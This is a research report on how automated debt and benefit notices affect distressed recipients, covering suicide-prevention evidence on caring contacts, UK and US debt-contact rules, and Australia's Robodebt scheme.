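The letter demanding that the carer repay a benefit doesn't mention suicide, so it gives her no death to imitate. The rules about methods, places, photographs, celebrities and suicide notes therefore don't apply to it, and the 13% figure can't be used to estimate how much harm such letters do. The rules would matter if she disclosed suicidal thoughts in the sender's chat window and a chatbot replied.

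The guidance also matters when people talk publicly about notices. Suppose a recipient dies by suicide and a campaigner says that a debt letter killed him. Thousands of other people may have received the same letter, and the rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause exists to protect readers like them. A campaigner can still criticise the sender, and an inquiry can still find that it acted wrongly, without presenting suicide as the natural result of getting such a letter.

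WHO's reasons for advising against prominent, repeated coverage of suicide don't apply to debt collection contact. Repeated news stories are dangerous because they encourage imitation, whereas a fifth reminder about a debt can be harmful because it feels like harassment. The case for fewer reminders therefore has to rest on research about collection, such as Murray and Bond's poll, not on media studies. Similarly, the advice against alarming headlines doesn't support a case against alarming first lines in letters, which British and American debt collection rules address directly.

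The most useful idea for letters is that people in trouble need to see a way through it. WHO applies this to stories by discouraging any suggestion that suicide solves problems and encouraging accounts of how people coped. For letters, the better argument is that O'Connor and Kirtley's model links entrapment to suicidal thoughts. A sender should therefore avoid wording that makes the situation sound hopeless, such as calling a decision "final" when the carer can still challenge it.

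The way forward that a letter offers also has to be credible, because an offer of help, like a recovery story, can fail if it seems out of the reader's reach. "We're here to help" means little if the only options are to pay in full within fourteen days or wait an hour on the phone. The carer needs to know that collection will stop while someone checks her hours, that she can repay an amount she can afford, and when she will get an answer. This is a reasonable inference from the psychology, but the media studies did not test it in letters that demand money.

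Leading with facts is also worth copying, though this recommendation is less certain. If a letter begins by listing false rumours about what happens to people who owe money, a frightened reader may remember the rumours. It is safer to begin with "You can keep getting your benefit while we check this", if that is true.

WHO's practical advice about listing sources of help applies almost unchanged to automated messages. The contact details should come early, the list should be short, and someone should keep checking the phone numbers. Automation makes this more important, because someone who gets a text at midnight needs a number that is answered at midnight, and one wrong digit in a template will reach every recipient.

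### Whether a helpline number is enough

Adding a helpline number is cheap, and organisations often treat it as their main protection for at-risk people. It helps only if the recipient reads as far as the number, rings, gets through and benefits from the call. To use invented figures, if half of recipients in crisis read the number, 2% of those ring, 80% of callers get through and half of those benefit, the number helps 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004 of them, or four in every thousand. That could easily justify a line of text, but the other 996 would not be helped by it.

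The hip hop song shows that publicising a helpline number can increase calls, but putting a number in a popular song about surviving a crisis is very different from putting one at the bottom of a demand for money. Research on helplines covers only what happens once someone calls. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, includes a study of 646 calls to a US crisis line for military veterans. In 84% of the calls, the person answering either resolved the problem or referred the caller to a local health provider. The reviewers judged the study to be at high risk of bias, and it didn't include veterans who saw the number and didn't call.

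For *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Americans aged 13 to 28 who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour. One had received automatic "call this number" replies after reporting such thoughts in surveys, and said they didn't seem helpful because they felt automated.

None of this shows that a helpline number in an adverse notice prevents suicide attempts, or that it does harm. Senders should include one, but they should not treat it as a safeguard against a frightening or false notice. They should also explain what each number is for. A crisis line can help the carer get through the night and a debt adviser can help her with a budget, but only the sender can correct the overpayment.

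It is harder to decide whether the notice should mention suicide. WHO says it is a myth that talking openly about suicide encourages it, so a sender need not avoid the word when someone raises the subject. But WHO also warns that flooding a community with reports about suicide can do harm, even when the reports are educational or encourage people to seek help. A council that put a suicide warning on every parking reminder would raise the subject with many people who weren't thinking about it. It could instead introduce the same helpline number with "if you are finding things hard to cope with".

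### Letters that asked for nothing

In the 1970s, the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto worried about people who had been in hospital because they were suicidal and then dropped out of care. He mailed them short notes saying he hoped things were going well, according to *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, an article on the research blog The Mental Elf. The idea came partly from letters he received while serving in the Second World War, which had made him feel remembered.

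Motto and his colleague Alan Bostrom tested the letters in a randomised trial of people who had refused further treatment or stopped it. Some received letters over five years, and the others received none. Fewer of those who received letters died by suicide. The result became famous because very few treatments of any kind had reduced suicide deaths in a randomised trial, and the letters cost little more than postage.

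Messages of this kind are now called *caring contacts*. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, pooled six randomised trials with 6,218 participants. After a year, people who received the messages had made fewer suicide attempts, but the results for deaths were compatible with either a decrease or an increase. Deaths are rare, and even six trials may include too few to show an effect, so this doesn't contradict Motto and Bostrom. However, the claim that the letters prevent deaths rests largely on their one old trial.

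The newest meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of help. It found 36 randomised trials and pooled 33. Seventeen of the 36 tested short courses of psychotherapy, and only eleven tested remote contact such as letters, postcards and phone calls. Across 23 trials, the odds of another suicide attempt were 28% lower with the extra help (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15 in every 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 11 would with the extra help. When Homan and colleagues used a method that tries to correct for missing studies, the odds ratio weakened to 0.84 and was no longer statistically significant, but they point out that this method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do.

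Suicidal thoughts also fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect that faded over time. Homan and colleagues did not pool data on deaths. They also did not report a separate result for remote contact, so the 28% does not measure the effect of sending letters.

Reviews don't always find similar effects on suicide deaths and attempts. *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* combines trials of many kinds of social support. Deaths were about half as common among people who got support (risk ratio 0.48, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.85), while attempts were 12% less common, though that estimate is uncertain. Skopp and colleagues instead found clearer results for attempts than for deaths. Small numbers of deaths and differences in the trials included could easily produce both patterns.

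Individual trials of postcards have had equally mixed results. In an Iranian trial with 2,300 participants, postcards reduced suicide attempts over a year, according to *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*. *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) compared 373 people who got postcards with 388 who didn't, and Homan and colleagues list that trial as showing no benefit. *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019) reports inconclusive results from a French trial of this combination in 23 hospitals.

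In a small British trial of letters, calls and a leaflet, hospital-treated self-harm went up. The review that reports this suggests that people who got the messages may have become more willing to go to hospital. Homan and colleagues' summary table marks the same trial as effective. Anyone who judges a message by hospital visits has to work out whether more visits mean more harm or more people getting help.

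### Automated texts and letters from strangers

The best test of an automated version took place in three Sydney hospitals. Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, randomised 804 people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. One group got the usual care, and the other also got nine texts over a year. The texts addressed recipients by name, expressed concern and encouraged them to phone a crisis service if they needed to. Recipients knew that a computer sent the texts and that they could not reply.

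Over two years, the text group had 22% fewer repeat episodes of hospital-treated self-harm per person (rate ratio 0.78, confidence interval 0.66 to 0.91). But almost the same share of each group returned to hospital for self-harm at least once, 24.1% with texts and 25.3% without, so the texts may have reduced how many times people harmed themselves again rather than how many people did. A few people with many visits can have a large effect on such a rate, and the researchers' check for this kind of problem was only narrowly reassuring (p-values from 0.08 to 0.11).

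Another reason for caution is that clinicians asked for consent only from people assigned to the texts and excluded those who refused, which may have left the text group slightly more willing to accept help. All four suicides were in the group without texts, but this is weak evidence about the texts' effect on deaths, because all four would fall in that group about one time in twelve even if the texts had no effect.

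Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied a far larger programme. Veterans who had contacted the US crisis line got nine cards over a year from a stranger, either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The researchers chose the signatory at random, and who signed made no difference. In the following year, 7.6% of those who got a clinician's cards attempted suicide, compared with 7.4% of those who got a fellow veteran's.

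To test whether the cards had any effect, Reger and colleagues had to compare recipients mainly with people who had called before the programme began. The rate of suicide attempts was about the same in both groups (hazard ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). If the comparison is fair, it rules out all but a very small benefit.

They also report that recipients were more likely to use mental health care. But in the raw figures, 70.9% of those who got cards had an outpatient mental health visit in the following year, compared with 75.1% of those who didn't. The increase appears only after adjusting for other differences, including whether the call came during the Covid pandemic. That adjustment may well be right, since the pandemic disrupted care.

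| Evidence | Deaths | Attempts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trials of caring contacts (Skopp and colleagues) | Unclear after a year | Fewer attempts after a year | Not studied |
| 33 trials of brief help, including therapy (Homan and colleagues) | Not pooled | 28% lower odds of another attempt | Small reduction that fades |
| Automated texts in Sydney (Stevens and colleagues) | Too few to judge | 22% fewer repeat episodes, but about as many people repeating | Not studied |
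| Cards from strangers to US veterans (Reger and colleagues) | No clear difference in deaths from any cause | No difference in attempts | Not studied |

### What a creditor could copy

Motto's letters differed from an adverse notice in at least three ways. They demanded nothing, they came from people at a hospital the recipients knew, and recipients could reply but didn't have to. Researchers don't know which of these differences mattered, if any. The usual theory is that the messages make people feel more connected to others and less of a burden, but *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (2026) still identifies a gap in research on how they work.

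The absence of demands is the hardest feature for a creditor to copy. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* explains that Motto's letters did not even ask people to use services or look after themselves. A creditor who adds "we care about you" above a sum and a deadline is still sending a demand. None of these trials is evidence that the kind sentence would protect the reader, and she might see it as a trick.

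It is less certain how much a familiar sender matters. The veterans' cards came from strangers and didn't reduce attempts, but that study had no group that got cards from someone they knew. The veterans also differed from Motto's recipients, and many were already in care. The carer already knows the benefits office, though mainly as the organisation seeking repayment.

The Sydney texts seem to have had some effect even though recipients could not reply. Young people may prefer to have that option, and a trial now under way compares two-way texts with one-way texts and with an improved version of usual care. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes another trial, in which people receive about 30 texts and can reply if they want to. Both trials are more relevant to a notice system than the Sydney study, because a frightened recipient will often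 want to reply, and somebody then has to read the reply.

Texts that a computer sends on a schedule also differ from texts that a computer writes. In Sydney, people wrote the messages with advice from a panel with experience of suicidality, and the computer only added names and dates. Most of the ten people Yi and colleagues interviewed disliked the idea of messages drafted by AI and approved by a clinician. They thought such messages would feel impersonal, and several wanted to be told if AI was involved. One said that a school recommendation a teacher had written with AI had "hurt a little bit". These were very few people reacting to an idea, and they might feel differently about a message that helped. For now, their reactions are a good reason not to present AI-generated sympathy as a person's own.

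In the trial closest to a creditor's situation, the sender is a health insurer. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* describes a plan for the insurer to learn when a member leaves jail and send template messages such as "you matter to us". The recipient may know the insurer mainly as a company that pays or refuses medical bills, so the results could show whether supportive messages from such a sender help.

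A creditor trying something similar should send the supportive message separately from any demand and first test it on a small, randomly chosen group. The American charity's phone calls about cancelled medical debts suggest that good intentions are not enough.

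## British and American rules on debt letters and calls

British law prescribes parts of some letters about overdue credit, so a creditor that wants to write a kinder letter can't choose every word. For decades the law also made lenders print warnings in capitals. It doesn't limit how often a lender can write or ring, whereas American rules set a number for phone calls but not for texts or emails. These rules wouldn't help the carer with her overpayment letter, because a benefits office isn't collecting a loan, but the British ones would apply if she also fell behind on a credit card.

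### A warning in capital letters

If a borrower misses several card payments, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the lender to send her a *default notice* before it can end the agreement or demand the whole balance early. CMS's *Consumer Credit Update*, a law firm briefing, explains that regulations from 1983 prescribe the form and content of these notices. The notice must identify the agreement, describe how she has broken it and list what the lender intends to do about it. If she can put the breach right, she must have at least fourteen days to do so.

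Until 2020, the lender also had to include several set statements in capitals or bold. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *More than 100,000 people in problem debt attempt suicide each year* (2018) reproduces three of them. One warned the borrower that if she missed the deadline, the lender might take further action against her "or a surety", without explaining that a surety is usually someone who has guaranteed the debt. Another told her she could ask a court for more time, and the third advised her to get help, for example from a solicitor, the local trading standards department or a Citizens Advice Bureau.

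Two of these three statements were there to help her. Helen Undy, then the charity's director, said the rules were meant to make sure people knew their rights and where to get help. The fixed wording has a sensible purpose, since a lender that wants its money quickly has little reason to advertise the right to more time.

But the capitals made the offer of help look the same as the threat. The letters often opened with a threat of court action, and the statements came later, among complicated details of the debt. Bond and Holkar found that people in difficulty tend to stop reading at the warning, so many would never have reached the advice. Even those who did might have taken the sentence about asking a court for time as another mention of court. Someone who can't pay a card bill is also unlikely to think she can afford a solicitor.

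In December 2018 the charity launched a campaign, Stop the Debt Threats, backed by groups including Samaritans, Citizens Advice and the Royal College of Psychiatrists. The charity's founder, Martin Lewis, argued that the law nearly forced companies to intimidate people, so even a well-meaning lender couldn't fix its letters. The charity wanted plainer language and a prominent offer of help.

Its evidence on letters came from 205 people with personal or professional experience of suicidality who answered an open call. This is good evidence that the letters frightened some people and left them unable to see a way out. It can't show how common that was, and it doesn't support Lewis's prediction that new wording "will save lives". Undy said more cautiously that the change could save lives but wouldn't fix everything.

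### What the 2020 amendment changed

The government agreed to change the wording, and *The Consumer Credit (Enforcement, Default and Termination Notices) (Coronavirus) (Amendment) Regulations 2020* (2020) came into force that December. According to Hogan Lovells' *Six months to make changes to CCA enforcement default and termination notices*, the changes ban block capitals, put the statements in a simpler order and move away from legal terms such as "judgment".

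| Part of the default notice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering of the set statements | Capitals or bold | No block capitals, though some wording must still stand out |
| Warning about the deadline | "further action set out below may be taken against you" | The same words in ordinary letters |
| "Surety" | No explanation | Explained as someone, typically a guarantor, who provided security for the debt |
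| More time to pay | A court may allow it | A court may allow it, and free advice services can help explore the option |
| Where to get help | A solicitor, trading standards or Citizens Advice | The Money Advice Service, or free services listed on an enclosed sheet |

The amendment changed only the capitalisation of the main warning. The advice on getting help improved more, because it now directs people to free debt advice. Lenders must still make parts of the warning stand out, but the amendment doesn't require them to do the same for the paragraph about help. That paragraph only has to come before the ones about asking a court for more time and about interest after a court decision. A lender could apparently move it close to the top, and the evidence on how people read these letters is a good reason to do so.

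It is hard to tell whether the new notice works better, because the campaign's evidence came from before the change. When the government consulted on reforming the Act in 2025, lenders still gave intimidating default notices as an example of avoidable distress, according to HM Treasury's *Policy statement on reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026). The Treasury also heard that people who feel intimidated by the required information may disengage. So removing the capitals probably didn't solve the problem, although lenders had a reason to criticise the legal requirements because they wanted more freedom over wording.

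These opinions don't measure whether more people rang for advice or asked for more time after the change. The six months lenders had to switch would have been an ideal time to test this by sending the old notice to some customers at random and the new one to the rest.

### Moving the wording out of the Act

The government now plans to repeal most of the Act's rules on information, including those on arrears letters and default notices. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, would write its own rules after consulting on them, and the Treasury doesn't want it to copy the old ones. The right to ask a court for more time would stay in the Act.

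One argument for change is that many people can't read what lenders send them. One in seven adults has literacy skills no better than those expected of a nine- to eleven-year-old, while credit card providers' materials require a reading age of anywhere from 11 to over 20. Peter Tutton of the debt charity StepChange welcomed the plan in the government's announcement, *Consumer Credit Act reformed to protect consumers and support modern finance*, because FCA rules would allow a "test and learn approach".

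Other consumer advocates want to keep some fixed wording. Debt advisers told the Treasury that common terms make it easier to give guidance. An adviser on the phone can explain a familiar sentence without seeing the letter. If each lender writes its own notices, some may be much clearer than today's and others worse, and a charity will no longer be able to check one text that covers every lender.

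The bigger dispute is about penalties. A lender that gets certain required information wrong may now be unable to enforce the agreement in court until it corrects the mistake, or may lose the interest and fees for that period. Consumer groups value these penalties because they apply without a regulator having to act. Lenders object that a trivial error can cost them a lot of money even when it hurt nobody. The government sided with the lenders and will repeal the penalties. It argues that the FCA can fine firms and order compensation, and that customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which didn't take these complaints until 2007.

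The penalties protect people from letters and calls less than one might expect. In *McGuffick v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2009), the court held that demanding payment, issuing a default notice and threatening legal action did not count as enforcing an agreement. Lawyers disagree about how widely that ruling applies, but the Treasury understands that lenders commonly keep chasing customers and hiring debt collectors when they can't enforce a debt in court. Repealing the penalties would therefore make little difference to how often people hear from lenders, but it would remove a strong financial reason to check the wording of every notice, just as lenders gain more freedom over that wording.

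The changes are part of the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had not become law when Salem and Borley (2026) discussed it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* on 4 November. In *Consumer Credit Act reforms*, KPMG expects no tangible effect before late 2027. Until the new rules start, lenders must keep using the prescribed wording.

### Seven calls in seven days

Congress banned abusive debt collection in 1977, but the first comprehensive federal rules under that law, known as Regulation F, took effect only in November 2021. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the rules, and its *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* covers phone calls.

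A debt collector must not phone someone repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. Intent is hard to prove, so the regulation adds a numerical test. The law presumes that a collector complies if it calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days and doesn't call again within seven days of a conversation about that debt. If a collector breaks either limit, the law presumes harassment.

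Evidence can overturn either presumption. Seven calls in one day could be harassment even though the total is within the limit. A collector that has reached the limit might justify an extra call to warn someone that the creditor will charge a late fee tomorrow. It can't justify an extra call to offer a "one-time only" discount that it could just as easily offer next week, because the collector created the urgency.

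Calls that get a busy signal don't count towards the limit, but calls that ring unanswered do. Calls made in the week after the person agrees to them don't count either, though this exemption ends early if the collector and the person speak before the week is up. In one of the CFPB's examples, a man emails a collector to say that it can ring him about repayment options, and the collector then makes eight unanswered calls in three days, none of which count. Software could easily treat every such reply as permission to call.

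Regulation F also has a limited reach. TCN, a software supplier, says the regulation covers collection agencies, debt buyers, collection law firms and loan servicers. Its list doesn't include banks that collect overdue credit card debt from their own customers.

Texts and emails don't count toward the call limit, so no set number of them automatically breaks the rule, but the general ban on harassment still covers them. According to the CFPB, sending numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days would likely be harassment, as would combining seven unanswered calls with multiple emails in the same week. A recipient can also tell a collector to stop using a particular medium.

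For *Evaluating Regulation F*, Ron-El and Kuehnhoff (2022) surveyed 117 American consumer advocates, nearly all lawyers, six months after the regulation took effect. Of the 48 who could compare texting before and after, 27 said collectors were sending more texts and three said fewer. The pattern for emails was similar but weaker. Most advocates thought collectors generally kept to the call limit but generally ignored requests to stop using a particular medium. A lawyer in Florida said clients hated texts most because they were immediate and felt intimate.

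Collectors may have moved to texts because texts didn't count toward the limit on calls. But the regulation also confirmed that they could use texts and emails, and the pandemic was changing the industry at the same time, so the survey can't separate these explanations. It also relies on lawyers, who mostly meet people with complaints. Still, the loophole is obvious. Washington state and Washington, D.C. have caps that cover electronic messages as well as calls.

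The federal limit remains in place. eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020) shows it in the federal code as of 16 July 2026.

### Four debts and four collectors

Because the limit applies to each debt separately, the total rises with the number of debts. A woman with four debts, each with a different collector, can receive

4 debts × 7 calls = 28 calls a week

while every collector stays within the presumption. That is four calls a day, every day. Putting all her debts with one collector wouldn't necessarily help. The CFPB gives the example of a single collector that makes 21 unanswered calls in a week about three debts and is presumed to comply. Student loans are an exception, since those under one account number count as a single debt.

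The figure of 28 calls a week assumes that she never answers. If she picks up and talks about a debt, its collector has to wait a week before calling about it again. Someone who always answers the first call would therefore get four calls a week, or 16 over four weeks, compared with 112 for someone who never picks up. The rule gives the least protection to people who avoid the phone out of shame or fear, although collectors do have more reason to keep trying someone they haven't reached.

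Even for a single debt, seven calls a week is about 30 a month, far more than the five a month at which heavy contact began in Murray and Bond's poll. British lenders can set themselves looser limits than this. In Bond's example, the limit of five calls a day would allow 35 a week on one product if the lender rang every day.

A limit on total calls would be harder to design because each collector would need to know about the others. To keep this woman to seven calls a week, each of her four collectors would have to stop after one or two.

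### A duty without a number

Under FCA guidance, British creditors should not contact people "at unreasonable intervals", but the guidance doesn't define unreasonable. Semple (2022), in *It's time to Stop the Debt Threats*, argued that this lets collectors contact people as often as they like. He had heard from people who received seven messages from the same creditor in seven hours.

Two broader sets of rules also apply, though neither sets a specific limit on the number of calls. The FCA's 2021 vulnerability guidance covers how firms should treat customers who are more likely to come to harm because of illness, bereavement, job loss or little money to fall back on. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

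Semple's green light overstates what lenders may do now that the Duty is in force. A lender that rings a customer many times a day can hardly claim that her distress was unforeseeable. The Duty also covers letters and texts, so a lender can't avoid it by switching from calls to those. In these respects the Duty is better than the American rule.

The British rule is much harder for recipients to enforce. An American can check a call log for an eighth call, whereas a British customer has to persuade her lender, and then perhaps the ombudsman, that the contact was harmful and that the lender should have foreseen the harm. Because the British rule sets no number, each lender has to choose when its software stops contacting people, and customers may never find out what that limit is.

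Firms also often don't know who is vulnerable, and they can't rely on customers to tell them. In research for the FCA's 2025 review of the guidance, which Bond summarises, 58% of customers with characteristics of vulnerability had not told any of their financial firms about their circumstances, sometimes out of embarrassment. Among those who had, 58% said the firm made changes as a result.

Britain is no closer to solving the problem of several creditors contacting the same customer. Some lenders have begun to limit contact per customer instead of per product, but this doesn't limit contact from other lenders. Lenders can use credit reference agencies to see whether a customer is behind elsewhere, but FCA rules did not require them to check, according to Credit Connect's *Over half people behind on payments say they've had suicidal thoughts* (2023). The agencies' records would show a lender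 how many other creditors a customer has, but not how often each one calls.

In June 2026 the FCA set out plans to clarify the Duty's rules, including those on vulnerable clients, and to simplify reporting, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA slashes reporting complexity in Consumer Duty overhaul* (2026).

### How much contact is useful

Creditors can fairly argue that too little contact is also dangerous. Suppose a lender adds a £12 fee to every missed monthly payment of £100. A customer it reaches after one month is £112 behind and may be able to catch up with a small change to her payments. After six months she is £672 behind and may need formal debt advice. With a strict limit on contact, some people could learn how far behind they are only when the default notice arrives.

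Lewis accepts much of this. He told Credit Connect that contact done well can help people understand what they owe and what to do next, but his charity argues that contact becomes harmful beyond a certain volume. Lewis added that swamping people is unlikely to improve creditors' chances of getting their money back. He may be right, but he gave no figures, and collectors presumably keep ringing because they believe it works.

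The two sides are mostly talking about different messages. The argument for early contact applies to the first letter or call, which tells the customer something she may not know. It is much weaker for the sixth unanswered call of the week about the same sum. A later message can be useful if it gives new information, such as an approaching fee or an offer to freeze interest. A lender could therefore limit the number of messages and also require a new reason for each one after the first.

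The charity has asked the FCA to collect detailed data from creditors on how often they contact people in arrears through every channel, and then to set limits. Collecting the data first is right, because creditors hold records that can help show whether heavy contact brings in more money. Those records alone might mislead, since someone who pays after a sixth call might have paid anyway. Creditors would learn more by capping contact for a randomly chosen group of customers and comparing that group's arrears, complaints and distress with everyone else's.

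## Robodebt: automated debt notices in Australia

British and American rules on debt letters and calls mostly assume that the debt is real. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients using a calculation that couldn't show whether they owed anything. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

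The technology was simple. No language model wrote the letters, and the central calculation was a division.

### Averaging a year's pay

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earns in each fortnight, so that she gets help when her income is low. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid her over a longer period, which could be a few months or the whole tax year.

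The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom Holmes had referred to it, describes how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, obtained a person's annual pay figure from the tax office and calculated a fortnightly average. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS inferred that the person had under-reported their income, and they had to prove otherwise.

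Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June. She earned A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she worked, and she correctly reports earning nothing in the 13 fortnights of her claim. Averaging divides her pay by all 26 fortnights of the tax year, which starts in July:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

On paper she now has A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight of her claim, or A$13,000 in all. How much she appears to owe depends on the rules of the benefit. Take an invented rule under which people can earn A$150 a fortnight freely and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. Her false debt would be

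13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525

and a 10% penalty would bring it to A$6,077.50, although she was entitled to every dollar of her benefit.

If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, averaging could have put her pay in the right 13 fortnights and produced no debt. But employers only had to state the tax year, so whether she got a demand could depend on how carefully payroll staff had filled in a form.

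Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but it misstates the earnings of people who move in and out of work or whose hours vary. These people are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

### Who had to find the evidence

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious differences. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the difference, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

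Under the new scheme, DHS planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, mostly without involving an officer. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from this scheme, and they depended on keeping staff out of the process.

This shifted the burden of proof to recipients. DHS largely stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so recipients, who had no such powers, had to find the records themselves. Some of the pay dated back five years, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

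### From the first letter to the debt collector

DHS's first letter gave the recipient a pay figure and the period it covered, and directed her to a website to confirm or correct them. She had 28 days, according to McCutchan's RMIT University fact-check, *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*. The wording ("You need to tell us") made a reply sound compulsory, but Holmes found that DHS had not issued the letters under any of its powers to demand information.

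DHS didn't warn people how it would use their answers. The woman in the example did earn A$26,000 that year, so she might well confirm a letter that gave that figure and the full tax year. DHS would then average the figure and raise a debt, as it could if she didn't reply.

DHS also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. Staff had drawn on "behavioural insights", research into how people make choices, and wanted to force recipients to reply online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, found that people rang general lines instead and waited a long time, as AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* recounts. Those who used the website had trouble uploading documents, and the site sometimes went down. DHS hadn't tested the screens with users.

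People who reached a staff member often got no useful help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes a department that had to hire short-term staff who lacked the knowledge to help. Recipients told a Senate committee, in evidence reprinted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), that staff couldn't explain their debts or contradicted what other staff had said. One person felt so beaten down that they paid the full amount.

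If a recipient didn't reply, DHS averaged their income and raised a debt. It wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check, so people who didn't reply often hadn't read the letter. In trials in 2015, about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have expected most people to end up with an averaged debt. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

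The debt notice didn't explain how the debt was calculated. DHS could add a 10% "recovery fee" without checking whether the person had done anything wrong. It then took money from their current benefit or, if they no longer received one, required them to arrange repayments. It could also take their tax refund. If they still didn't respond, DHS brought in private debt collectors, and many people first learned of their debt from a collector.

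The government referred A$955 million of these debts to three collection companies, according to The New Daily (2023). The companies recovered A$97 million, about 10%, and were paid A$11.6 million. The inquiry heard that they threatened legal action. The low recovery rate may reflect how many debts were wrong, how little money people had, or both. Either way, sending nearly 300,000 debts to collectors led to a great deal of contact and recovered little of the money.

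### The number of people and the money

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. An article in Eureka Street puts it at 526,000 and reports that the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of saving money.

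The government cancelled every debt that rested even partly on averaging, because the method was unlawful. The refunds show how many people had a debt that the government could not justify, but not how many owed nothing, since Holmes accepted that some recipients had been overpaid. Eureka Street therefore goes too far when it describes all 526,000 as people who did not owe the money.

### Warnings before and after the launch

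In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff warned that the debts could be wrong. That same year, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, raised reservations about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same.

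In September 2016, DHS went from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. By January 2017 the press was reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister about the inaccurate averages, the penalties and the lack of help from staff. Ministers defended the scheme, but Holmes concluded that this was when the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically.

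The Ombudsman could have stopped the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) gave him a new legal opinion supporting income averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS explained away the 2014 opinion with a false account of how the scheme had changed. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it. Ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

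The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution because it didn't have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

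Robodebt was a failure of human decisions as well as software. People knew before the first letter went out that averaging was a crude method that produced errors. The software allowed them to repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times without an officer signing each debt.

### People the department knew were vulnerable

DHS could mark a person's file as vulnerable, for example because of homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness, but this evidently didn't keep everyone with such a mark out of the scheme. According to figures McCutchan cites, 663 people whom DHS classed as vulnerable received a first letter and later died of any cause.

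The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme point to several weaknesses in these safeguards. The Commission said Services Australia, which replaced DHS, should write down whom it means to exclude from a compliance programme and build the exclusion into the technical specifications. It should also stop marks from expiring automatically and speak to the recipient before removing one. Automatic expiry would be particularly dangerous in a scheme that went back five years, because a mark from a crisis in 2013 could have lapsed by 2016 while the person was still ill.

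Another recommendation was to record anything that makes it hard for a person to deal with a compliance check, even if their current payment doesn't require them to look for work. Someone who is well enough to receive a pension without trouble may still be unable to reconstruct five years of wages online.

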